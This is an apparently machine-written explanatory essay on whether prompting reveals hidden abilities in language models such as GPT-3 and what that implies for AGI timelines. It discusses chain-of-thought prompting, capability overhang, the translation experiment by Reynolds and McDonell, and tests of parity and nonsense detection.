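# Hidden abilities revealed by prompting, and what they imply for AGI timelines

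## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and a prompt is the text that a person gives it to continue. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under the prompts people have tried so far. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has varying definitions, but here it means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. Researchers have repeatedly seen a model fail a task under one prompt and succeed under another, with no change to the model. Some of them conclude that tests understate what existing models can do, and that AGI is closer than test scores suggest. Critics dispute this, arguing that the gains from better prompts are narrow or that much of them comes from how the tests are designed.

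### What a language model does with a prompt

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, define a language model as a model that estimates the probability distribution over text. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers pretrain the model by running it over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which many early studies of prompting used, has 175 billion weights. After pretraining alone, a model is called a pretrained model or base model. Most models that the public uses have also been trained to follow instructions. In both kinds, the weights don't change while people use the model, so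 a new prompt changes only the input.

Developers track pretraining with a single number, the loss, which measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training. The loss correlates with how useful a model is on average across many tasks, but people cannot infer from it which particular skills the model has. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), a model can fail consistently at a task that a new model, trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well. People have to discover a finished model's abilities by testing it, which means writing prompts.

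A zero-shot prompt contains only the question or an instruction. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples, such as arithmetic word problems, before the question, and the model continues the pattern. The examples do not change the model's weights, so the next user starts from the same model, although few-shot prompting is often described as "learning".

Software also has to choose each token of the answer from the model's probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Under sampling, it draws a token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often, so a model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Running a model many times and keeping the most common answer is therefore another way to get better answers from it. Elicitation is the general name for these methods, which include prompts,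 tools, repeated sampling and light further training.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a benchmark score is usually the share of questions on which the output matched the key. The outputs are free text, so researchers must also decide which part counts as the answer. Kojima and colleagues took the first part that fitted the expected format, so if a model produced "probably 375 and 376", they scored 375. Small choices like this can change a score a lot. In one of their tests, a coin starts heads up, people flip it or leave it alone four times, and the model must report whether it is still heads up. Plain zero-shot prompting scored 12.8% with an answer cue fitted to the format of the question and 53.8% with the stock cue "The answer is". Neither score is evidence that the model can do the task, since guessing would score about 50%.

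### One question, two prompts

Hugging Face's *GSM8K math reasoning*, a page with a few-shot prompt for school arithmetic, contains roughly this question: A server room has nine computers, and staff install five more each day from Monday to Thursday. How many computers are there now?

A plain zero-shot prompt gives this question followed by "The answer is", so the model has to produce the number next. A model that goes wrong might answer 14, counting one day's delivery instead of four days' worth.

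The other prompt gives the same question and then "Let's think step by step." The most likely continuation is now an explanation that Monday to Thursday is four days, that five computers a day for four days makes 20, and that adding 20 to the original nine makes 29. Both outputs are illustrations, since the 14 is an invented mistake and the reasoning follows the worked solution in the prompt. But Kojima and colleagues did use this procedure, sending the question and the model's reasoning back to the model with the cue "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and scoring the number that followed.

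Intermediate reasoning of this sort is called a chain of thought, and getting it with a fixed phrase and no solved examples is called zero-shot chain of thought. It could help partly because every word a model produces becomes part of the input for the next word, so the model can use the steps it has already written. A contributor to the forum thread *Impact of Let's think step by step is all you need* called this using the text as a "cognitive workspace". On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, the phrase raised one OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%.

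The phrase does not work on every model. Another reader in the same thread tried it at least ten times on GPT-J, a weaker model, with a problem about petrol prices, and every attempt failed. GPT-J did once get the right answer, 375, to the simpler multiplication problem that was the thread's example, but it did so by making up three numbers and adding them. The phrase could not give GPT-J an ability it lacked, and one correct answer was poor evidence that it had the ability.

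### The argument in five steps

The case for hidden abilities and a nearer AGI runs like this:

1. A score records what a model did under one prompt.
2. Another prompt can get a better result from the same weights.
3. This holds for many abilities, including some that nobody has found yet.
4. So measured performance understates ability.
5. So AGI is nearer than scores suggest.

Step 1 follows from how benchmarks work, so it doesn't need an experiment. Anyone can check it by reading which prompt, decoding method and scoring rule the testers used. The coin test shows why the step matters.

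Step 2 calls for a controlled comparison in which only the prompt changes, the model, questions and scoring stay the same, and there are enough questions to rule out luck. Testers should also choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, because the best of fifty prompts on a given test will look good partly by chance. Many published comparisons come close to this standard, and the winning prompt is not always the one that asks for more reasoning. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some problems under standard prompts, and that limiting the length of answers reversed the order. The preprint presents this as proof that large models have superior latent capabilities which one-size-fits-all prompts obscure. The masking affected 7.7% of benchmark problems, though,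 so the result supports step 2 well and broader claims only modestly.

Step 3 extends the argument from observed cases to unobserved ones. Successful prompts are not enough on their own to support this step, since researchers publish the prompts that worked and choose tasks on which they expect a gain. Better evidence would be a wide sample of tasks, picked before anyone knew whether prompting helped, with the failures reported too. It would also help to know how often testers have declared a model unable to do something that somebody else then got from the same weights. Kojima and colleagues worded their own claim carefully, writing that one phrase's success on very different reasoning tasks "hints at" untapped abilities and that broad cognitive capabilities "may be extracted" by simple prompting. The same phrase brought no gain on the two commonsense benchmarks they tried.

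Step 4 depends on the size and direction of the error in scores. If better prompts raise a score from 70 to 72, the original score understates ability, but by too little to matter much. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance under a default set-up and under the best set-up known. A laboratory that tests with carefully tuned prompts has already closed part of this gap before it publishes a score. The gap may also change as models improve. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), detailed and heavily structured prompts stopped helping beyond a certain level of capability and could then make results worse. If that pattern is general, a plain prompt comes nearer to the best available one as models get stronger. Scores can also overstate ability, for example when test questions have leaked into the training text or when a prompt gives part of the answer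 away.

A prompt that works can show that a model has an ability, but a prompt that fails doesn't rule the ability out, because a different prompt might have worked, as *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out. Any model could therefore have undetected abilities, which favours the argument, but this doesn't show how many there are.

Step 5 depends on facts that prompting experiments don't provide. The hidden abilities would have to be ones that AGI requires and current models seem to lack, such as finishing a long project. The forecast being corrected would also have to be based on scores that weren't already adjusted for hidden abilities. Even then, the forecast should shorten only by the time ordinary progress would have taken to produce the same abilities, which could be weeks or years.

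### Two meanings of "capability overhang"

People who make this argument often call the unseen part of a model's ability a "capability overhang". Related phrases are older, and the term now has a second meaning that is easily confused with the first.

Writers on AI forecasting first used "overhang" for computers. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software, so the first such system could quickly be followed by many more. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a forum wiki entry, describes a close variant in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. The entry cites a 2012 book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". The idea therefore predates the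 prompting results by about a decade, although the citation does not establish who coined the term.

In 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, the forum post *Are we in an AI overhang?* applied the word "overhang" to money and the will to spend it. Its author estimated that the computing for GPT-3's training cost about $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development. A system a hundred times larger was therefore already affordable, and the author expected projects of that size within months. Nine months later, in the comments, the author conceded that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". The author still believed the unused room existed, but had misjudged how hard it would be to persuade anyone to pay for larger systems. The same mistake is possible with a model's hidden abilities, because we can't infer how soon an improvement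 will come from the fact that there is room for it.

None of these older terms refers to abilities inside a finished model. That sense appears in *Import AI 310*, the 28 November 2022 issue of Jack Clark's AI newsletter (Clark, 2022). Clark was discussing the researcher Jason Wei's list of 137 "emergent" abilities, tasks that small models do very badly and larger ones suddenly do much better. He took the list as a sign of a "capabilities overhang", meaning that "today's models are far more capable than we think" and that the techniques for exploring them are immature. He argued that people knew of these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each, so there could be others that nobody had thought to test for. Clark may not have coined the phrase, since his sub-heading describes the overhang as getting "more and more significant everywhere you look", as if readers already knew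 the term. The following March, Simon Willison's Weblog (2023) quoted him as saying that GPT-4, "like GPT-3 before it, has a capability overhang", and that at release neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do.

Clark's evidence only partly supports his conclusion. Researchers identify an emergent ability by comparing a small model with a larger one, and the two have different weights. Clark's list shows that abilities arrive unpredictably, which is a good reason to suspect that testers miss some. But step 2 needs evidence of a single model failing under one prompt and succeeding under another, which the list does not provide.

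The newer meaning is about users. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how ordinary people use them. Osborne's post on that report, *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), describes it as the gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everyone else. OpenAI's measurements compare heavy users with typical ones, which the company acknowledges is an imperfect proxy for the gap between typical users and the limit of the technology. "Deployment gap" is a plainer name for this meaning.

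The two gaps call for different evidence and have different remedies. Researchers measure an elicitation gap by holding the model fixed and improving the set-up around it, and a deployment gap by studying how people use models whose abilities may already be well known. Steps 1 to 4 concern only the elicitation gap. The deployment gap could be very large even if every benchmark score were exactly right, and training more office workers to use AI would not make any model more capable.

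In practice the two are hard to tell apart. In 2026 One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick's newsletter, used "capability overhang" for the difference between what models can do and what almost anyone does with them. In the same article, Mollick says he did not know that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a complex 3D modelling program, until he asked for a book trailer and the model used Blender to make one. The ability was new to him, but the anecdote doesn't show whether it was also new to the people who had tested the model. It would be evidence of an elicitation gap only if it was new to them too.

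## Why a failed prompt does not show a missing ability

In the summer of 2020 OpenAI gave a limited group of people access to GPT-3, and some of them soon published lists of things it got wrong. On 17 July the writer Gwern Branwen reminded GPT-3's users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means running the model on a prompt and reading the output. He wrote that in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, so "the failure was mine". *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (Sabeti, 2020) made the same point, that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

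### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

Saying that a model cannot do a task means that no possible prompt would get it to do the task. One failed prompt is not enough to show this, because an untried prompt might work, and a single success would disprove the claim. Gwern therefore told testers to ask whether any prompt works, rather than whether a particular one does.

He compared the problem to giving a child an IQ test. A child who is frightened, bored or hostile can easily score far below their ability, but hardly anyone gets a high score by accident. A base model is harder to test than a child because it does not aim to score well. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) argued that GPT-3's training texts came from thousands of people with every degree of ignorance, so predicting text well includes reproducing the mistakes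 a particular writer would make. For this reason nost thought that prompting tends to "vastly underestimate" what a model can do in principle.

Sabeti's demonstration shows the effect on a small scale. Each prompt contained a made-up story title and author name, and only the sentence above them changed. One version described an award-winning short story, and another described a story from fanfiction.net, a website for amateur fiction. Sabeti took the first five stories from each of four such prompts. The "award-winning" stories were the most polished, and the "fanfiction.net" stories had more spelling and grammatical errors. Sabeti judged the quality by eye and left out 4 of 24 outputs because they weren't stories, so this is only a rough test. But a tester who had seen only the fan fiction would have underrated GPT-3's prose.

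The more often prompts would work if a model had an ability, the more their failure suggests that it doesn't. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that if it does, each new prompt has a 20% chance of bringing it out. Ten independent failures multiply the odds by 0.8^10, or about 0.11, which lowers the probability that the model has the ability to roughly 10%. If each prompt had only a 2% chance of working, the same ten failures would lower it only to about 45%. Failures are therefore some evidence that the ability is missing, but testers rarely know the success rate, so they can't easily tell how strong the evidence is. Ten prompts in one person's usual style also tend to fail together, which makes them weaker evidence than ten independent failures.

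The same arithmetic applies to successes, so Gwern's word "prove" is sometimes too strong. A model that knows nothing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so one right answer can at most double the odds that it has the ability. A correct answer to "What is six plus eight?" is better evidence, because the model could have given many wrong numbers. Even so, a model that gives the right sum three times in ten knows something about addition but is too unreliable to use as a calculator. The asymmetry between successes and failures concerns whether a model has an ability, and has little bearing on how reliable that ability is.

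### Gwern's four usual causes of failure

Gwern's rule of thumb was that GPT-3's errors usually came from a short context, a bad prompt, the encoding of the text or random sampling. He considered explanations such as "language models will never solve X" only after ruling these out.

A model's context is the text it can take into account at once. For GPT-3 it was 2,048 tokens, which had to hold both the prompt and the answer. In a longer exchange, the beginning fell outside this window, so the model could contradict a fact or break a rule only because the relevant text was no longer in its input. The limit also restricted how many solved examples a tester could supply. Current models accept far longer inputs, so this cause of failure matters much less now.

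A bad prompt leaves it unclear what kind of text should come next. If someone asks how many eyes a horse has, GPT-3 may start a knock-knock joke because such a short question could also appear in a joke. When Gwern asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 kept writing fan fiction or one-line reviews of famous novels instead. He fixed this by writing the first two or three sentences of a sample parody, which the model completed before producing dozens more.

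The encoding problem is less obvious. GPT-3 receives text as tokens from a fixed list of about 51,000 words and fragments, so it has no direct access to spelling or individual digits. The splits can also be erratic. For example, "10" may be one token or two, and a number like 70710 can break up in several ways. Testers could sometimes get round this by changing only the format of a question. Matt Brockman, another early user, ran thousands of arithmetic problems and found that GPT-3's accuracy rose several-fold when the numbers had commas in them. Gwern found that GPT-3 did better on anagrams when he put a space between the letters, since each letter then became its own token.

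Random sampling can make a model give a wrong answer even when it assigns the highest probability to the right one. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), and at higher temperatures it draws less probable tokens more often. One test item described an eight-year-old whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. At temperature zero, GPT-3 wrote that the child was born in Barcelona, but at 0.7 it wrote Tokyo. A higher temperature suits fiction, where variety is welcome, but makes little sense for questions with one right answer.

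Gwern also noticed that GPT-3 could fail a problem when it had to answer immediately but solve it when prompted to write out steps. This effect is large enough to discuss separately.

### Two failures that a different set-up reversed

One of Gwern's cases was the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different meanings in a sentence about a river and one about a loan. Guessing gives 50%. OpenAI reported a score slightly below that for GPT-3, while the best systems, which had extra training on the task, reached 85%. Gwern reported that better prompts raised GPT-3's score above 70%, even though a reader of OpenAI's result could reasonably have concluded that the model had no grasp of word senses.

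Correcting for guessing makes the size of this change easier to judge. On two-way choices, a model that could answer 40% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 70%, and one that could answer 70% would score 85%. So OpenAI's prompt hid a real ability, but that ability was still well short of the best available. The 85% may also somewhat overstate GPT-3's ability if the people who wrote the better prompts compared them on the test questions.

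In the other case, the critics Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wanted to test GPT-3's common sense but could not get access to it. They tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones it handled reasonably. Douglas Summers-Stay, who did have access, then ran the rest on GPT-3 directly. By Gwern's account, it solved half of them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 runs, most of which were in pairs that tried the same question at two different settings.

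Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had written the questions to be hard, kept no record of the ones they discarded and included near-duplicates. The totals are indeed useless as a measure of GPT-3's common sense. They are more informative about whether a failed prompt shows a missing ability, because AI Dungeon had already failed on every question and 45% of the runs on GPT-3 then succeeded.

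However, more than the prompt had changed. AI Dungeon's developers had trained the model further on adventure stories, cut its replies short at certain points and, according to Gwern, used the older GPT-2 for the first reply to any custom prompt. The case is good evidence against judging a model by a product built on it, but weaker evidence that rewording a prompt can reveal an ability, since showing that requires comparing prompts on the same weights.

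The other half of the questions also need explaining. In one of them, somebody with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." It did so at temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain the answer. A better prompt might have fixed it, but nobody has shown that one would.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed and ran them on a newer version. Four of the answers were right, one was questionable and one was wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running 80 of the original questions on the newer version. They judged 50% of the answers to be successes, against 45% of the runs in 2020. They also objected that someone who retests only past failures can detect only improvement. For example, when asked how many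 frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the newer version answered five in 2022.

The two versions had different weights, so none of this isolates the effect of a prompt. But the objection also applies to Gwern's rule in practice. When outputs vary from run to run, some failures will become successes on a second attempt with nothing changed, and some successes will become failures. A tester who keeps revising the prompts that fail and never reruns the ones that worked will see abilities appear but never disappear.

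### The French translation experiment

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) reports a more controlled comparison. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 usually did much better with solved examples in the prompt than without, and many readers concluded that the model learned the task from the examples. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that OpenAI's prompts without examples were bad. They had the budget and time to test only one task, translating French into English, on a standard set of test sentences from 2014.

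Reynolds and McDonell used two GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold access to, Babbage and the larger Curie. OpenAI had not published the models' sizes, but they inferred that these were the 6.7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight models in OpenAI's results. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short word sequences also appear in a human translation of the same sentence.

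They reran OpenAI's prompt format and then tried two of their own. The "simple colon" prompt was "French:" followed by the sentence to translate, with "English:" on the next line. The "master translator" prompt was the French phrase followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:".

| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, OpenAI's published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
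| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the bare colon prompt with no examples scored 33.3, against 27.9 for ten examples in OpenAI's format. It also beat the rerun of OpenAI's own prompt without examples by almost 15 points. On Babbage, the colon prompt scored 23.5 against 25.1 for the ten examples, so the claim that a good plain prompt beats examples does not hold there for this wording. The master translator prompt scored 26.5 on Babbage, beating the ten examples by only 1.4 points.

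Adding ten examples to the colon prompt changed Curie's score from 33.3 to 33.4 and Babbage's from 23.5 to 24.1. Adding a single example lowered both models' scores by more than five points. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the models were treating the example as part of a continuing story, so its content appeared in the next translation.

The experiment shows that a plain prompt can beat ten examples under the same conditions on one model, but not that plain prompts beat the best use of examples. OpenAI's published score for the 13-billion-weight model with 64 examples was 38.3, higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell obtained, and they could not repeat that test because the web service limited the length of the prompt. The scores are also uncertain, because their rerun with one example came out seven to ten points below OpenAI's published scores. They attributed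 the gap to possible changes in the service or to settings that OpenAI had not disclosed.

Reynolds and McDonell also said that small formatting changes easily improved many of OpenAI's worst prompts without examples, particularly for question answering, but they reported scores only for translation.

### Whether examples locate a task or teach it

"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" draws a broader conclusion from its translation results, which it calls task location. On this view, GPT-3 learned many tasks during pretraining, and the examples in a prompt mainly indicate which of them to perform. Translation supports this view because ten pairs of sentences contain almost none of the vocabulary and grammar of French, so the model must have had that knowledge already. If ten pairs improve the score, they must do so by making the request clearer.

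Their analysis of the failures supports this. With OpenAI's prompt and no examples, many outputs made no attempt to translate, such as another French sentence or a row of underscores like a blank for a student to fill in. BLEU averages over the test set, so a score of 20 could come from uniformly mediocre translations or from good ones mixed with these non-attempts. Reynolds and McDonell recommended reporting scores with and without such outputs. They predicted that removing them would bring the scores with no examples and with 64 examples much closer together.

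Soon afterwards, a follow-up experiment by the blogger janus, which nost summarised, separated the two kinds of failure and gave the prediction some support. The results seemed to confirm that GPT-3 attempted a translation less reliably when the prompt had no examples, but that its attempts were about as accurate as those it made with examples. Janus also found that larger models got a greater share of their improvement from the instruction alone, rather than from the examples. This suggests that larger models need examples less, even though they also gain more from them, as OpenAI had stressed.

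We can't learn from translation whether examples ever teach, though, because the training text was full of translations. Janus tested GPT-3 on a task where the method matters more, sorting lists of five whole numbers, and the result was mixed. GPT-3 sorted 28% of the lists correctly when given a plain English description of the task, 50% when given ten solved examples, and 76% when given a prompt that looked like documentation for Python code, with no examples. The code-style prompt contained no additional information about how to sort, so the gain from 28% to 76% fits task location well. The ten examples also raised accuracy by 22 points, and we can't tell from this result alone whether they clarified the request or contributed something to the method.

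Reynolds and McDonell and janus all left open that prompts can teach a model something. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that GPT-3 is "often" not learning from the examples, and they recommended examples for tasks with an unusual format. Janus thought that GPT-3 did pick up new information from a prompt, just as it continues a story consistently with what the prompt has revealed about the characters. If a prompt only points to a task, the ability belongs to the model, but if it supplies part of the method, some of the credit belongs to the person who wrote it. The evidence favours the first explanation for French translation, but it doesn't automatically carry over to other tasks.

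### What could count as evidence of absence

If testers can always blame a failure on the prompt, no result could ever show that a model lacks an ability, and the claim that it has hidden abilities would be unfalsifiable. A commenter in the forum thread *GPT-3 a disappointing paper* made an early version of this complaint about GPT-3's usefulness. The commenter wrote that GPT-3 might be "secretly useful" in ways OpenAI's paper didn't convey, but that one could say the same of any paper.

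Gwern did conclude that GPT-3 lacked certain abilities, including parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or an even number of ones. In the thread *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, one user reported testing whether GPT-3 could learn this from examples, with spaces between the digits to avoid the encoding problem. GPT-3 mostly copied the previous line. It also assigned probabilities close to 50:50 to "0" and "1" as the next token, which is stronger evidence that it lacked the ability. Gwern reported the same result from his own tests, and said the split stayed there however many examples he put in the prompt.

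This is much better evidence than a list of wrong answers. Reading the probabilities directly removes the randomness of sampling. The strings were short enough to fit in the context, the spaces dealt with the encoding, and the extra examples should have made the request clearer. The probabilities did not tilt towards the right answer, as they should have if the model had even a weak ability to track parity.

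A model's probabilities can also reveal knowledge that its outputs don't show. OpenAI had published a chart in which small models answered "George Washington" whichever president the question asked for, and an accompanying note suggested that only models with billions of weights grasped the order of the presidents. nost instead gave GPT-2 models a chronological list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at the probabilities for each next name. The smaller models often didn't rank the right name first, but they frequently had it in their top ten. That is a low bar, but on parity the probabilities showed no sign of the ability at all.

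Even the parity finding has limits. The same answer noted that GPT-3 might manage the task if prompted to write out the steps, and another user later maintained that it could follow such a procedure almost perfectly, with occasional slips. The user who asked the question had also described the rule backwards, calling for a 1 when the count was even, while the sample answers gave a 1 when it was odd. A tester who pasted in both the description and the examples would have given GPT-3 contradictory instructions. A claim that a model lacks an ability therefore has to specify the kind of prompt it covers. In this case, GPT-3 could not judge parity in a single step from examples, which is a narrower claim than that it could not judge parity at all.

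A claim that a model lacks an ability is stronger when there is also a reason to expect the lack. Gwern predicted that no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, because its text encoding had removed most of the information about how words sound. GPT-3 could repeat rhymes that were common in its training text, but it couldn't reliably find new ones. He reported that many users tried to prove him wrong and failed. A single prompt that produced new rhymes on demand would have refuted the prediction.

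These cases answer the strict form of the objection, but part of it remains. When testers have only tried a few prompts, a hidden ability and a missing one would produce the same scores. The fact that a failed prompt doesn't show an ability is missing is no reason to assume it is hidden, and anyone who claims that a particular ability is hidden still has to find a prompt that reveals it.

### Who supplies the skill

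Successes can also mislead, because a person often picks them out. Gwern described his GPT-3 poetry as a matter of curation. He had read 50 to 100 poems from the largest GPT-2 model to find one worth showing, but with GPT-3 and a good prompt he needed to read only about five, sometimes three. That drop is evidence of improvement, but the poems he chose to show reflect his taste as well as the model's writing.

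If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, a person who reads a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of finding at least one acceptable answer. If they publish it, the model will look competent, but a user who runs the prompt once will almost certainly get an unacceptable answer. Choosing the best of many poems takes judgement that the model may not have. But when answers are easy to check, as with code that has to pass tests, software can do the choosing, and the model and software together could fairly count as having the ability.

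A person who tries twenty wordings of a prompt uses knowledge of the language and the task to work out what went wrong with each. According to nost, testers who do this are evaluating a "(human + machine) super-system" rather than the machine alone. This matters for AGI because a system working alone would have to write its own prompts, and nobody knew how well it could do that. Janus replied that people would gradually automate prompt writing and output filtering. That is reasonable, but an ability that appears only after such automation comes partly from the automation.

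The post by nost also gives a fair criterion for when to credit the model. If a single prompt works on every variation of a task, the model must know how to do the task, because it handles each new case without further help. Successes that need a new wording for each question, or somebody to pick out the good answers, don't meet this criterion.

### The "Yo be real" prompt

Early users noticed that GPT-3 answered absurd questions as if they made sense. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker asked how many bonks there are in a quoit, and GPT-3 answered three. This looked like a failure to recognise nonsense. Sabeti soon took up Lacker's questions in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, and the dispute revived when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter cited similar answers. The LessWrong user rictic replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, using a prompt that told GPT-3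 to answer sensible questions and respond "yo be real" to nonsensical ones. With this prompt, GPT-3 seemed able to tell them apart. This fits Gwern's pattern well, since a failure under one prompt became a success under another.

Davis (2022) suspected that the prompt had brought out a different ability, that of telling ordinary questions from unusual ones. If so, GPT-3 would also answer "yo be real" to meaningful questions on odd subjects. He made the test fairer by allowing a third response, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and by adding an example of each kind of response. He then ran about 25 questions and published every result.

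GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting hangs within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" to several easy ones, such as whether anybody in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It answered seven questions, five of them correctly. When Davis ran some of the questions with rictic's original prompt, GPT-3 still replied "yo be real" to the meaningful questions that had received it before, and it gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know". Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at telling the three categories apart, but was "certainly not reliable".

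As Gwern's rule implies, the failures of Davis's prompt can't prove that GPT-3 was unable to recognise nonsense, since another prompt might have worked. But Davis was checking the claim that GPT-3 had this ability. The original successes came from questions that were either ordinary or absurd, so a model that reacted only to how unusual a question was would also have passed. Sensible but strange questions can distinguish that reaction from recognising nonsense, and GPT-3 failed on some of them.

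One success shows that a model can produce that output under that prompt. To conclude that the model has a particular ability, a tester also needs cases in which a simpler trick would give the wrong answer. The argument for hidden abilities requires this further evidence, because AGI forecasts depend on what abilities models have rather than on isolated outputs.

### Guessing the task and doing it

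nost, who raised the most careful early doubts about measuring models with prompts, accepted Gwern's main point that a bad prompt can hide an ability. But nost thought this was also a reason to distrust the successes. A model's score depends both on whether it works out what the prompt is asking for and on whether it can do the task, and readers tend to attribute the whole score to its ability to do the task.

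A model can fail a prompt because it misunderstood the request, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. Larger models are better at working out the request as well as at doing the task. If a larger model scores higher on a fixed prompt, part of the improvement may come from better guesses about what the tester wanted. In that case, the prompts would understate each model's ability but exaggerate the growth in ability from one model to the next.

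As an alternative, nost proposed "ecological evaluation," which gives the model a direct signal of what the tester wants, as a biologist does for an animal by putting food at the end of a maze. In practice this means some training on the task. By this standard, OpenAI's results for GPT-3 were puzzling. With a few dozen examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained on each task. In July 2021 nost wrote that no one knew whether GPT-3 was far more capable than its prompts had shown or the increase in size had added very little ability.

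In November nost withdrew that statement. A March paper had shown that training prompts, instead of writing them by hand, made GPT-type models competitive with BERT models of similar size. The correction supports Gwern, since it means hand-written prompts had not brought out everything those models could do. The question remained open for GPT-3, because nost knew of no comparable result for a model that large.

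The translation scores are a small piece of evidence against the worry about exaggerated growth. With OpenAI's format and no examples, Curie beat the smaller Babbage by 2.8 points. The gap was 9.8 points with the simple colon prompt and 6.4 with the master translator prompt. The clearer prompts widened the gap, so the unclear one had been hiding more of the larger model's ability than of the smaller one's. One task and two models can't settle which pattern is more common, but they do show that testers comparing models have to look for a good prompt for each one, because the error from a poor prompt can differ between models in size and direction.

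## How one added sentence raised reasoning scores

According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the history of the technique, some early users of GPT-3 found in July 2020 that it could solve simple multiplication problems if they set up a fictional conversation with a character who worked through the problem step by step. It failed most of these problems when it had to answer at once. In May 2022 Kojima and colleagues reported that one fixed sentence could achieve much of the same effect, which they measured on twelve benchmarks. People who believe in hidden abilities cite this result more than any other.

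### Step-by-step prompting from 2020 to early 2022

Zachary Robertson's *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020) is an early record of the technique. Robertson was using GPT-3 through the game AI Dungeon and wanted it to add up a list of numbers. He asked how it would do this in two steps, and prompted it again when it explained the first step badly. He then split the procedure between two sessions of the game, one that returned the first number on the list and another that kept the running total. This worked, although he had to discard two replies and GPT-3 struggled with larger sums. He almost quit several times while looking for the right prompts.

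A commenter on the post warned that such demonstrations look most impressive when it is hard to see how much work the person put into the prompt. Another reader pasted a similar question into the game and got two muddled steps and the name of a programming function. Robertson replied that the reader had given up too early and should have kept giving the model more information, as he had. GPT-3 could carry out the small steps, but a person guided it and connected the two sessions.

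Reynolds and McDonell argued in 2021 that GPT-3 "already knows many procedures" for working through problems, so a general phrase should be enough to start one. One phrase they tried was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They put it after a question that defined f(x) as x times x and asked for f(f(3)). GPT-3 correctly wrote that f(3) is 9, but gave 27 as the final answer instead of 81. They did not score the phrase on a benchmark.

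Reynolds and McDonell identified two problems. If a model gives its answer first, any reasoning after it can only justify that answer, so the reasoning has to come first. The tester must also get the answer in a form that software can read. They dealt with this by interrupting the model and inserting "Thus, the correct answer is". They tracked the probability GPT-3 gave to those words after each token and inserted them when it peaked.

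Meanwhile, academic groups were getting models to show their working in other ways. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate calculations on what they called a scratchpad. They also tried putting worked examples in the prompt, but Kojima and colleagues note that on their tasks this did worse than training. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no training. They rewrote each solved example in an ordinary few-shot prompt so that its answer included the reasoning. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, this raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

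Wei's team did not report how the models performed without examples. Readers could therefore assume that the models had learned step-by-step reasoning from the examples, and testing that assumption required a prompt without them.

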